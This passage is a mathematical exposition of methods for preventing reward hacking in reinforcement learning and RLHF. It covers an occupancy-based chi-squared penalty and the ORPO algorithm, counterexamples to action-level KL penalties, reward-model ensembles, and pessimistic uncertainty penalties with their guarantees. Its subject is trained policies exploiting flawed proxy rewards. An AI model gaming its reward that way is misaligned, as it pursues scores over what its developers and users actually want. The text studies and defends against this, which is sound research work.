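$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}})}\right).$$

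The left side is the improvement in true reward, measured in standard deviations. A developer can estimate everything on the right side except $r$ from samples of the two policies' behaviour.

The proof starts by standardising both rewards, so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Call the standardised true reward $Z$ and the standardised proxy $\tilde Z$, and write

$$\tilde Z = rZ+e.$$

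The remainder $e$ is the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain. Under the reference, it has mean zero and variance $1+r^2-2r\cdot r=1-r^2$. Under the trained policy, the average of $\tilde Z$ is the average of $e$ plus $r$ times the average of $Z$. A gain in proxy reward can therefore come from a gain in true reward or from an increase in the average of $e$, and the proof limits that increase.

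Because $e$ averages zero under the reference, subtracting that average changes nothing:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[e]=\sum_{s,a}(\mu_\pi-\mu_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}})\,e=\sum_{s,a}\Big(\sqrt{\mu_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}}\;e\Big)\left(\frac{\mu_\pi-\mu_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}}{\sqrt{\mu_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}}}\right).$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the product of the square roots of the two sums of squares. Applied here, it gives

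$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[e]\;\le\;\sqrt{\sum_{s,a}\mu_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}e^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{s,a}\frac{(\mu_\pi-\mu_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}})^2}{\mu_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}}}=\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}})}.$$

The first square root is the standard deviation of $e$ under the reference, and the second is the square root of the chi-squared divergence. Subtracting this limit from the proxy gain and dividing by $r$ gives the theorem.

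Unlike the KL inequality behind the action-level penalty, this limit holds for heavy-tailed errors with finite variance, such as those that follow a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. The advantage comes from using chi-squared rather than from comparing occupancies.

Multiplying the right side by $r\sigma_{\tilde R}$ and dropping the constant gives an objective for training:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}})},\qquad \lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

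The factor $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ puts the penalty in the proxy's units, so doubling every score doubles the penalty. The factor $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is the standard deviation of the unexplained part of the standardised proxy. It is 0.87 at $r=0.5$, 0.44 at $r=0.9$, and still 0.14 at $r=0.99$. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same definition but optimises for the worst case over all rewards with the assumed correlation.

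Suppose training raises the proxy reward by half a standard deviation at a chi-squared divergence of 0.5. If $r=0.9$, the theorem guarantees that the true reward has risen by at least 0.21 standard deviations. If $r=0.5$, it guarantees only that the true reward has not fallen by more than 0.22 standard deviations.

A worse proxy does not guarantee a larger improvement, despite the $1/r$ in front of the bracket. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument also limits the gain in standardised proxy reward to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so the guaranteed improvement is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times $(1-\sqrt{1-r^2})/r$. This factor rises from 0.27 at $r=0.5$ to 0.63 at $r=0.9$.

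The bracket is zero for the reference policy, so a policy that maximises the objective must make it at least zero. Its true reward is therefore at least the reference policy's. With the right coefficient and exact optimisation, reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it is impossible, though the policy may not improve on the reference policy either.

### What the bound requires

Estimating $r$ takes some access to the true reward, such as trusted scores for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. If a developer assumes too high a correlation, the penalty is too small and the guarantee fails. Setting $\lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}$ would be large enough for any positive correlation, but no policy could then beat the reference on the penalised objective, because the proxy gain can never exceed $\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{\chi^2}$. To learn anything, the developer has to assume that $r$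 is above some level. Instead of estimating $r$, Laidlaw and colleagues tried coefficients from $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ down to a hundredth of it in their simulators and compared the true reward of the resulting policies, which developers can't normally do.

The condition on visited states also rules out some improvements. Chi-squared divergence is infinite if the trained policy enters a state that the reference never enters, so the bound gives no guarantee and the objective will never favour an improvement that requires such a state. The penalty is also large for states that the reference rarely enters. Suppose a policy raises the share of time it spends in one state from 0.01% to 1%, taking the extra time evenly from the others. The chi-squared divergence is then about 0.98. With $r=0.9$, the objective favours this change only if the proxy reward in that state is about 44 standard deviations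 above the average elsewhere. The penalty therefore suits a reference policy that already behaves well some of the time.

Even among states that the reference visits often, the bound may never rise above zero. Lemma A.3 proves that for every $r$ between 0 and 1 there is an environment where a policy could raise both rewards, yet no policy makes the bound positive. With $r=0.5$, the construction in the proof reduces to three outcomes, each of which the reference policy produces a third of the time:

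| Outcome | True reward | Proxy reward | Share under the reference | Share under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Second action | −1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| No choice available | 0 | −1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The policy chooses between the two actions two-thirds of the time and has no influence otherwise. It should always take the first action, which raises the true reward from 0 to 0.67 and the proxy reward from 0 to 0.33. But the chi-squared divergence is then 0.67, and the penalty, which is the coefficient of 0.71 times the square root of the divergence, is 0.58. This is larger than the gain in proxy reward. A smaller shift towards the first action reduces the gain and the penalty in the same proportion, so the penalty is still larger. The objective is therefore highest at the reference policy, and training doesn't improve on it.

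Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that this does not happen everywhere. For every $r$, there is an environment where the bound can be positive and maximising it yields a policy with the highest possible true reward. They found no general condition that separates the two situations, so they rely on experiments to argue that the objective is useful in practice.

### A four-state counterexample to action-level penalties

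*Correlated Proxies* proves in Theorem A.5 that an action-level penalty cannot offer the same protection in general. The theorem covers every penalty that is an increasing function of an f-divergence, such as KL or chi-squared, between action distributions. For each such penalty and each $r$ between 0 and 1, the proof constructs an environment where some policy beats the reference on the penalised objective but earns less true reward.

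The environment has four states, A, B, C and D. A policy that starts in A, B or D stays there. In C, one action keeps the policy in C and the other moves it to D. With $r=0.5$ and a discount factor of 0.99, the policy starts in A or B with probability 0.375 each, in C with probability 0.24875, and in D with probability 0.00125. At each step in C, the reference policy moves to D with probability 0.01 and the trained policy does so with probability 0.02.

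| State | True reward | Proxy reward | Occupancy under the reference | Occupancy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| B | −1 | −1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 0.125 | 0.083 |
| D | −1 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.167 |

The proxy reward matches the true reward in A and B, where the reference policy spends three-quarters of its time, and has the wrong sign in C and D. Under the reference policy, both rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so their correlation is $0.75-0.25=0.5$.

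If a policy leaves C with probability $p$ at each step, its occupancy of C is

$$\mu(C)=\frac{0.01\times 0.24875}{1-0.99(1-p)}.$$

This gives 0.125 for $p=0.01$ and 0.0835 for $p=0.02$. Doubling the exit probability moves 0.0415 of the occupancy from C to D. The proxy reward rises by twice that, or 0.083, and the true reward falls by 0.083.

The two policies' actions differ only in C, where the KL divergence is

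$$0.98\log\frac{0.98}{0.99}+0.02\log\frac{0.02}{0.01}\approx 0.0039.$$

This averages 0.00033 per step when weighted by the trained policy's occupancy of C. An action-level KL penalty would need a coefficient of about 254 to cancel the gain in proxy reward.

The chi-squared divergence between the state occupancies is $2\times 0.0415^2/0.125=0.0276$, and its square root is 0.166. The coefficient from Theorem 5.1 is $\sqrt{1-0.5^2}=0.866$, so the penalty is 0.144. This is larger than the gain of 0.083, so the reference policy scores higher under the penalised objective.

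These penalties differ in both the divergence they use and the distributions they compare. In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk about the paper, Laidlaw (2025) recommended replacing KL with chi-squared and action distributions with occupancy measures. The four-state environment shows how much each change contributes. The table gives the coefficient at which each penalty cancels the gain from doubling the exit probability. In the last column, the discount factor is 0.999, the exit probability rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the starting probabilities are constructed in the same way.

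| Penalty | Coefficient needed, discount 0.99 | Coefficient needed, discount 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Action-level KL | 254 | about 2,600 |
| Square root of action-level chi-squared | 2.9 | 9.1 |
| Occupancy KL | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Square root of occupancy chi-squared | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Much of the difference between 254 and 0.5 comes from the square root, which makes a small divergence much larger. But the coefficient required for both action-level penalties also grows with the horizon, because an ever smaller change in action has the same effect on where the policy ends up. The coefficients for the occupancy penalties stay the same. The theorem holds for every action-level penalty because a long enough horizon makes any such penalty too small.

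Taking the square root of chi-squared also matters for small changes to the policy. Near the reference policy, halving a change roughly halves the gain in proxy reward but cuts a KL penalty to about a quarter, so some small change always improves the penalised objective. Even with a coefficient of 254, the best policy under the action-level KL objective leaves C about 1.4% of the time and loses 0.043 of true reward. The square root of chi-squared shrinks in proportion to the change. In this environment, the occupancy penalty is 1.7 times the proxy gain for any increase in the exit probability, so no increase improves the objective.

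The proxy gain is half of $\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{\chi^2}$ both here and in the three-outcome example, and the correlation is 0.5 in both. Yet one policy lowers the true reward and the other raises it to its maximum. Any rule that uses only the proxy gain, the divergence and the correlation must therefore allow both changes or block both. The occupancy penalty blocks both, so keeping its guarantee means giving up the change that improves the true reward.

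Real tasks resemble the four-state environment mainly when the effects of an action last a long time. A policy that enters D can't leave, so a 1% risk of entering it at every step adds up. Where a policy can easily recover from a mistake, a small change in its actions usually changes occupancy only slightly, and the choice between the penalties matters less.

### How ORPO estimates the penalty

In the four-state environment the occupancies have a formula. In a traffic simulator there are far too many states to count, and the developer can only run each policy and record where it goes. Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), works from such recordings. (Odds-ratio preference optimisation, an unrelated method, has the same initials.)

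ORPO turns the penalty into a change in the reward, so that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can handle it. Differentiating the objective with respect to the policy's parameters $\theta$ gives

$$\sum_{s,a}\nabla_\theta\mu_\pi(s,a)\left(\tilde R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\chi^2}}\cdot\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s,a)}\right).$$

This is the usual policy gradient with the bracketed expression as the reward. The bracket contains two unknowns, the chi-squared divergence and the ratio of the occupancies, and ORPO estimates both with a second neural network called a discriminator. Each round of training has five steps:

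1. Run the current policy and the reference policy, and record the same number of trajectories from each.
2. Train the discriminator $\hat d$ to tell which policy each recorded state-action pair came from. If a pair is three times as common under the trained policy, the best prediction is odds of three to one. The discriminator's output is the logarithm of the odds, so a perfectly trained discriminator would give $\log(\mu_\pi/\mu_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}})$.
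3. Estimate the chi-squared divergence by averaging $e^{\hat d}-1$ over the pairs from the trained policy.
4. Replace each reward with $\tilde R-\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\hat\chi^2}}\,(e^{\hat d}-1)$. Subtracting 1 adds the same amount to every reward, so it doesn't change which policy is best.
5. Update the policy on the adjusted rewards with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that keeps each update small. Then go back to the first step.

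In the four-state environment, after the exit probability has doubled, the policy visits D 1.33 times as often as the reference does and C 0.67 times as often. With $\lambda=0.866$, the adjusted reward is −0.73 in D instead of 1, and 0.73 in C instead of −1. The next update therefore makes the policy more likely to stay in C, as it should. For an occupancy penalty based on KL, the adjusted reward is simpler, $\tilde R-\lambda\hat d$.

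ORPO is more demanding than an action-level penalty because it trains a second network and also runs the reference policy in the environment in every round. But it needs only samples of the reference behaviour, so in principle it could use recordings of human drivers even if the probabilities of their actions are unknown.

The penalty's accuracy also depends on the discriminator. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the discriminator's output with the exact log-ratio for one policy in the glucose simulator and found a close match. Large ratios were a problem because exponentiating the output magnifies any error, so they capped the adjustment to the reward and ignored the top and bottom 1% of values when estimating the divergence. Without the cap, training failed with numerical errors, but making the cap ten times larger or smaller had little effect. The cap also stops the penalty from growing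 for states that are extremely rare under the reference policy. Theorem 5.1 relies on that growth, so its guarantee applies to the ideal objective and not strictly to the algorithm.

ORPO can compare state-action pairs, as above, or states alone. Theorem 5.1 holds for state-only occupancy if both rewards depend only on the state, and the proof is the same. Ignoring actions can only lower the divergence, because two policies that visit the same states may still act differently in them. In the four-state environment, it lowers the penalty only from 0.145 to 0.144. Where several actions lead to the same states, the state-only variant doesn't penalise the policy for switching between them, even if the true reward depends on the action. With each variant at its best coefficient, the better of the two earned more true reward than the action-level penalties in all four of Laidlaw and colleagues'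 simulated environments, but the better variant differed between environments.

The penalty also depends on how states are described. Adding detail, such as the time of day or the colour of each car, can only increase the divergence between the two occupancy measures, even if the detail has nothing to do with the reward. A discriminator that detects these differences would penalise harmless changes, so a developer has to decide which features matter before the algorithm can measure change. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* also argues that ORPO optimises against one fixed proxy and gives no strong guarantee for other proxies with the same correlation.

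## The case for penalising uncertainty about the reward

An uncertainty penalty lowers the reward only where little evidence supports the score, whereas the KL and occupancy penalties grow with every departure from the reference policy. A response that the reference policy would almost never produce can therefore keep its full score under an uncertainty penalty if labellers have compared plenty of similar responses.

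An ordinary reward model outputs a single number, which does not indicate whether the labellers compared thousands of similar responses or none. Developers can estimate the uncertainty by training several reward models and comparing their scores, or by examining the last layer of a single model.

### Three ways to combine several reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained ensembles of five reward models. They trained every model on all the comparisons, because a reward model trained on less data predicts preferences less accurately. The models in an ensemble differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training data. The five models can give a response different scores when the comparisons don't determine its score. All five started from the same pretrained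 model, so training the ensemble took much less compute than pretraining a larger model.

If the models give a response the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$, three rules turn them into one reward:

$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{worst}}=\min_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{var}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\cdot\frac1k\sum_i\big(R_i-R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2.$$

The mean includes no penalty for uncertainty. It reduces the effect of one model's mistake, but a large enough overestimate by that model still gives the response a high score. The worst-case rule, which takes the lowest score, avoids overestimating a response as long as at least one model doesn't overrate it. It has no coefficient to tune, but it gives a good response a low score whenever a single model underrates it.

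The third rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, and Coste and colleagues found that a weight of $\lambda=0.5$ worked best for best-of-N. The variance doesn't show whether an outlying score is higher or lower than the rest. Scores of 2, 2, 2 and 6 have a mean of 3 and a variance of 3, and so do scores of 4, 4, 4 and 0. The rule therefore treats the two responses identically, although the 6 may be an overestimate and the 0 may reflect a real flaw.

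### Three responses and four reward models

Suppose four reward models score three responses to the same prompt:

| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.005 | 2.00 |
| B | 4.0, 3.8, 0.2, 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.62 | 1.69 |
| C | 4.1, 4.0, 4.2, 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 0.005 | 4.10 |

Between A and B, the mean favours B, while the minimum and the variance rule favour A. The variance rule would also favour B if its weight were below about 0.38.

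Choosing A is right if the third model has detected a flaw in B that the others missed. If the third model is mistaken, the penalty has made us reject the better response. We can't tell which is true from the scores alone, but training favours responses with high scores, so it tends to find ones that some of the models overrate.

Now suppose C is a long, confident and wrong answer with a true reward of 1. All four models overrate it because the labellers usually preferred longer answers. The models agree, so all three rules rank C first. Ensembles do not protect against errors that all their members share, and only experiments can show how common those errors are.

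The scores also need a common zero before we combine them. Because comparisons determine only differences between scores, one model's scores for a prompt might all be three points lower than the other models' scores. The minimum would then nearly always come from that model, and the rest of the ensemble would have almost no effect. Subtracting each model's score for the same reference response from its other scores for that prompt removes the offset.

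### One formula for all three rules

The three rules look unrelated, but Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them from a single formula. They describe the reward for a response by a probability distribution $p(r)$ instead of a single number. An imaginary adversary may replace $p$ with another distribution $Q$ that has a lower average reward, but has to pay $\beta$ for each nat of KL divergence between them. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

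$$\tilde r=\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|p)\Big\}.$$

To solve this, define a version of $p$ tilted towards low rewards:

$$Q^*(r)=\frac{p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}}{C},\qquad C=\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

For any $Q$, the log-ratio $\log(Q/Q^*)$ equals $\log(Q/p)+r/\beta+\log C$. Averaging under $Q$, multiplying by $\beta$ and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|p)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^*)-\beta\log C.$$

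Only the first term on the right depends on $Q$, and it is zero when $Q=Q^*$. The effective reward is therefore

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

When $\beta$ is very large, $e^{-r/\beta}$ is close to $1-r/\beta$. The logarithm of its average is then close to $-\mu/\beta$, where $\mu$ is the mean reward, so $\tilde r$ approaches $\mu$. This is the mean rule, because the penalty for changing the distribution $p$ is so large that the adversary leaves it almost unchanged.

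For very small $\beta$, suppose $p$ gives equal weight to the scores of $k$ reward models. Taking the lowest score $R_{\min}$ out of the average gives

$$\tilde r=R_{\min}-\beta\log\Big(\frac1k\sum_i e^{-(R_i-R_{\min})/\beta}\Big).$$

At least one term in the sum equals 1 and none exceeds 1, so the average is between $1/k$ and 1. The effective reward is therefore between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\min}+\beta\log k$, and it approaches the minimum as $\beta$ goes to zero.

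If the uncertainty is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $e^{-r/\beta}$ is $\exp(-\mu/\beta+\sigma^2/2\beta^2)$. The formula then reduces to

$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta},$$

which is the variance rule with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$. A weight of 0.5 corresponds to $\beta=1$.

The next table applies the formula to A and B. The last column uses the Gaussian version for B, although B's scores are far from Gaussian.

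| $\beta$ | A | B | B, Gaussian version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.86 | 2.87 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.69 |
| 0.05 | 1.96 | 0.27 | −23.2 |

The exact formula switches from B to A when $\beta$ falls below about 1.6. At $\beta=0.05$ the Gaussian version gives B a reward of −23.2, although no model scored it below 0.2. Hahami and colleagues point out that the Gaussian version can fall below the lowest score, but they still recommend it as the default because a small ensemble provides too little information about the distribution beyond its mean and variance. Even the variance is hard to estimate, with a relative error of about 71% for five models. The exact formula is safer when $\beta$ is small and one model disagrees sharply with the others.

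The formula gives a value for $\lambda$ without tuning only because Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's $\beta$ equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty. They do this for simplicity and acknowledge that the two coefficients have different purposes. At $\beta=0.05$ the formula gives $\lambda=10$, twenty times the value that worked best for Coste and colleagues in best-of-N, which has no KL coefficient. Hahami and colleagues suggest that tuning $\lambda$ may compensate for an ensemble whose spread is a poor measure of its real uncertainty. They report no training runs that test the formula's value.

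They also show that uncertainty can raise the effective reward. If we treat $e^{r/\beta}$ as evidence, as Korbak and colleagues do in their Bayesian account of the KL penalty, averaging over the uncertain reward gives $+\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$. This is never less than the mean, and for response B at $\beta=1$ it is 3.66. A developer who wants only the highest expected reward would use the mean, because a policy's expected reward depends on each response only through its mean reward. Lowering uncertain scores therefore needs a further justification. One is that a bad response does more harm than an equally good one does good, and another is that training selects the responses whose scores are too high.

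### Why overestimates do more harm than underestimates

Offline reinforcement learning, which chooses a policy using a fixed set of recorded data, has a theory of this selection effect. RLHF with a fixed reward model is a similar problem, because no new human judgements arrive to correct a mistake. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, begin with any choice based on an estimate. Let $f(x)$ be the true value of option $x$ and $\hat f(x)$ its estimated value. Let $x^*$ be the best option and $\hat x$ the one with the highest estimate. For every $x$, $\hat f(\hat x)$ is at least $\hat f(x)$, so

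$$f(x^*)-f(\hat x)\;\le\;\big[f(x^*)-f(x)\big]+\big[f(x)-\hat f(x)\big]+\big[\hat f(\hat x)-f(\hat x)\big].$$

The left side is the loss from choosing $\hat x$. The inequality holds for any $x$, so the first two terms are small if there is at least one good option whose value we haven't underestimated much. The last term is the overestimate of the option we chose. To guarantee it is small, we need to know that no option is badly overestimated.

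Suppose the estimated reward $\hat f(x)$ differs from the true reward by at most $u(x)$, and let $x^*$ be the option with the highest true reward. Choosing the option with the highest $\hat f$ can lose up to $u(x^*)$ plus the largest $u$ among all the options. Choosing the option with the highest $\hat f-u$ loses at most $2u(x^*)$, because $\hat f-u$ never exceeds the true reward. If the uncertainty is 0.1 for the best option and 3 for the least certain one, penalising uncertainty reduces the bound on the loss from 3.1 to 0.2.

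Pessimism doubles the amount that uncertainty about the best option adds to the regret bound, but removes the amount added by uncertainty about all the others. This helps when the data cover a few good policies well and most other policies poorly. Buckman and colleagues argue that real tasks are usually like this, because there are far more possible policies than data and most policies are bad. Subtracting only a fraction $\alpha$ of $u$ gives a bound between those for no penalty and the full penalty, and they expect the best $\alpha$ to lie between 0 and 1.

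Buckman and colleagues also analyse methods that penalise departures from the policy that collected the data, which they measure by total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences between probabilities). These methods are pessimistic too, but they treat distance from that policy as the uncertainty. Collecting more data doesn't reduce this penalty, so even unlimited data might not lead to the best policy. A KL penalty with a fixed $\beta$ has the same weakness, because the penalty for a given change stays the same after labellers have provided ten times as many comparisons, whereas an uncertainty penalty shrinks.

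### Uncertainty from the last layer of one reward model

Training with an ensemble of large reward models requires keeping all of them in memory and running each one on every response. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate the uncertainty from a single reward model. The model's last layer represents each prompt and response by an embedding $e$, a list of $d$ numbers, and the score is a weighted sum of those numbers. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the uncertainty in a score to the weights, because these are learned only from the preference data, while the embedding benefits from pretraining on a vast amount of text.

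To measure it, they add up the embeddings $e_i$ of all the responses in the comparisons and compute a confidence width for each new response:

$$M_D=\lambda I+\sum_i e_i e_i^\top,\qquad U=b\,\sqrt{e^\top M_D^{-1}e}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is a small constant that makes the matrix invertible (not the weight in the variance rule), and $b$ depends on the data and the confidence level. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, $\lambda=1$, and the data consist of 99 responses with the embedding $(1,0)$. Then $M_D$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. Another response at $(1,0)$ has a width of $0.1b$, while a response at $(0,1)$ has a width of $b$.

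Developers can invert $M_D$ once, before training begins. Computing each width then takes about $d^2$ multiplications, or 17 million for an embedding of 4,096 numbers, far fewer than the billions of operations that a large reward model performs for each token.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the reward model's error is at most $U$ plus a constant. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, and the constant covers error that the last-layer weights can't explain. The constant is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect which responses have the largest error bounds, but the actual error it covers may vary. For example, a good response and a bad one with the same embedding get the same score and the same bound.

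The labellers' choices don't appear in $M_D$. Like the KL penalty, the width measures a distance, but from the responses that people compared rather than from what the reference policy tends to write. A response can be very improbable under the reference policy and still have a small width if its features are common in the data.

$M_D$ also counts each response separately, although a comparison gives information only about the difference between two responses. If both responses in every pair contain bulleted lists, $M_D$ treats lists as thoroughly covered, even though no comparison has tested whether people like them.

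Developers could subtract $U$ from each score, but Zhang and colleagues argue that this is too pessimistic. Suppose one response has the embedding $(1,1)$ and another $(1,-1)$. The first reward weight is known to be 2, while the second could be anything between −1 and 1. Each response could have a reward as low as 1, so penalising each response separately lowers both scores from 2 to 1. But if the second weight lowers one reward, it raises the other by the same amount, so a policy that produces both responses equally often earns 2 on average.

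Their method, AdvPO, therefore looks for the single set of plausible weights that is worst for the policy as a whole. It measures the policy's reward relative to a set of reference responses, such as responses from the SFT model. If $g$ is the difference between the average embeddings of the policy's responses and the reference responses, the penalty is

$$b\,\sqrt{g^\top M_D^{-1}g}.$$

In a simple case, this is almost the penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues derived from correlated proxies. Take one prompt with a finite list of possible responses, and give each response its own coordinate in the embedding. If the data contain $n$ responses sampled from the reference policy and $\lambda$ is negligible, the diagonal entries of $M_D$ are about $n\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$. If the reference policy also supplies the reference responses, $g$ is the change in probabilities, $\pi-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$,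 and

$$g^\top M_D^{-1}g=\frac1n\sum_y\frac{(\pi(y)-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}=\frac{\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{n}.$$

The uncertainty penalty is then $b/\sqrt n$ times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. For a given $b$, quadrupling the data halves this coefficient, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues' coefficient depends on the correlation and does not necessarily fall as the data grow. With a realistic embedding, the penalties also differ because comparisons of one response provide evidence about others with similar features.

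### What pessimism guarantees, and which data it needs

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a guarantee for pessimistic reward estimates in RLHF. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features $\phi(x,y)$, which could be the last-layer embedding, and that labellers choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. For $n$ comparisons of responses $y_{i1}$ and $y_{i0}$ to prompt $x_i$, they use the differences in features,

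$$\Sigma_D=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_i z_i^\top,\qquad z_i=\phi(x_i,y_{i1})-\phi(x_i,y_{i0}).$$

Fitting the reward model gives estimated weights $\hat\theta$. With high probability, the true weights are inside an ellipsoid centred on $\hat\theta$. The ellipsoid is narrow in the directions that the comparisons tested often and wide in those they rarely tested. The pessimistic method evaluates each policy using the worst weights in the ellipsoid and picks the policy with the highest value of

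$$\hat J(\pi)=\hat\theta^\top(\bar\phi_\pi-v)-f_n\,\big\|\Sigma_D^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_\pi-v)\big\|.$$

Here $\bar\phi_\pi$ is the policy's average feature vector, and $v$ is a fixed vector that sets the zero point, much like the reference responses in AdvPO. The size of the ellipsoid, $f_n$, falls in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$ for $d$ features. (If the data leave some direction completely untested, a small multiple of the identity matrix makes $\Sigma_D$ invertible.) With high probability, the chosen policy's true reward falls short of the best policy's by at most

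$$2f_n\,\big\|\Sigma_D^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_{\pi^*}-v)\big\|,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy. The factor of two has the same source as in Buckman and colleagues' argument.

The coverage condition is that the norm in this expression stays bounded. The comparisons must cover the directions in which the best policy's average features differ from $v$, but they need not cover any other policy. The bound also holds with any other policy in place of $\pi^*$, so if the data don't cover the best policy, the method still does almost as well as the best policy the data do cover. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor.

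They then show that the ordinary estimate can fail when the coverage condition holds. Their example has one prompt and four possible actions:

| Action | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

The data contain $n-1$ comparisons between actions 1 and 2 and one comparison between actions 2 and 3. There is a 27% chance that the labeller prefers action 2 to action 3, although action 2 is worse by one point, and the fitted weight on the first feature is then positive. For large $n$, the fitted model ranks action 1 or action 2 highest in more than half of those cases, and both are at least a point worse than the best action. The expected loss is at least 0.1 for any $n>1$, because the extra comparisons between actions 1 and 2 give no information about the first feature.

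Action 4 appears in no comparison, but its features equal those of action 1 minus those of action 2, and those two actions were compared $n-1$ times. With $v=0$, the norm for action 4 is therefore close to 1, and its penalty shrinks as $n$ grows. The norm for action 1 is about $\sqrt n$, which cancels the decrease in $f_n$, so its penalty stays large. The pessimistic method's loss falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

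An ensemble of models that differ only in random seed would not help in this example. The fitting problem has a single solution, so all the members would converge to the same wrong weights and agree completely. Neural networks trained with different seeds do differ, but this guarantee applies to the ellipsoid, not to ensemble disagreement.

The assumption of known features is also restrictive. When Zhu and colleagues allow nonlinear rewards, their error bound contains a term that doesn't vanish as the amount of data grows. They note that the method may not be directly usable with a neural network and suggest approximations, including a penalty for moving away from the original policy, which keeps the trained policy where there are data. Their theory therefore also supports the KL penalty, as a rough form of pessimism.

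The guarantee also assumes that some set of weights reproduces the true reward exactly, which Ackermann and colleagues (2025) consider almost impossible. If they are right, the confidence widths can shrink to zero while the estimated reward is still wrong. The error in Response C's estimated reward is of this kind if more comparisons would continue to favour longer responses.

### Whether the KL penalty already provides enough pessimism

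Zhu and colleagues' counterexample has no KL penalty, so the policy can put all its probability on one overrated action. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that with the KL penalty, training on the reward estimate without an uncertainty penalty can be enough. They assume that rewards are between 0 and 1 and that the true reward is one of $N$ candidate functions. For each candidate $r$, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and renormalises them, so no response becomes more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as under the reference policy. Data that cover the reference policy therefore also cover every policy that training could choose, up to that factor.

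To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best value of the KL-regularised objective with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{6}{\beta}\,e^{2/\beta+1}\,\frac{C_0\log(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

comparisons, where $C_0$ measures how well they cover the reference policy. This number grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, which matches the best earlier result for a pessimistic method. The plain estimate also takes less computation, because it requires no confidence bounds.

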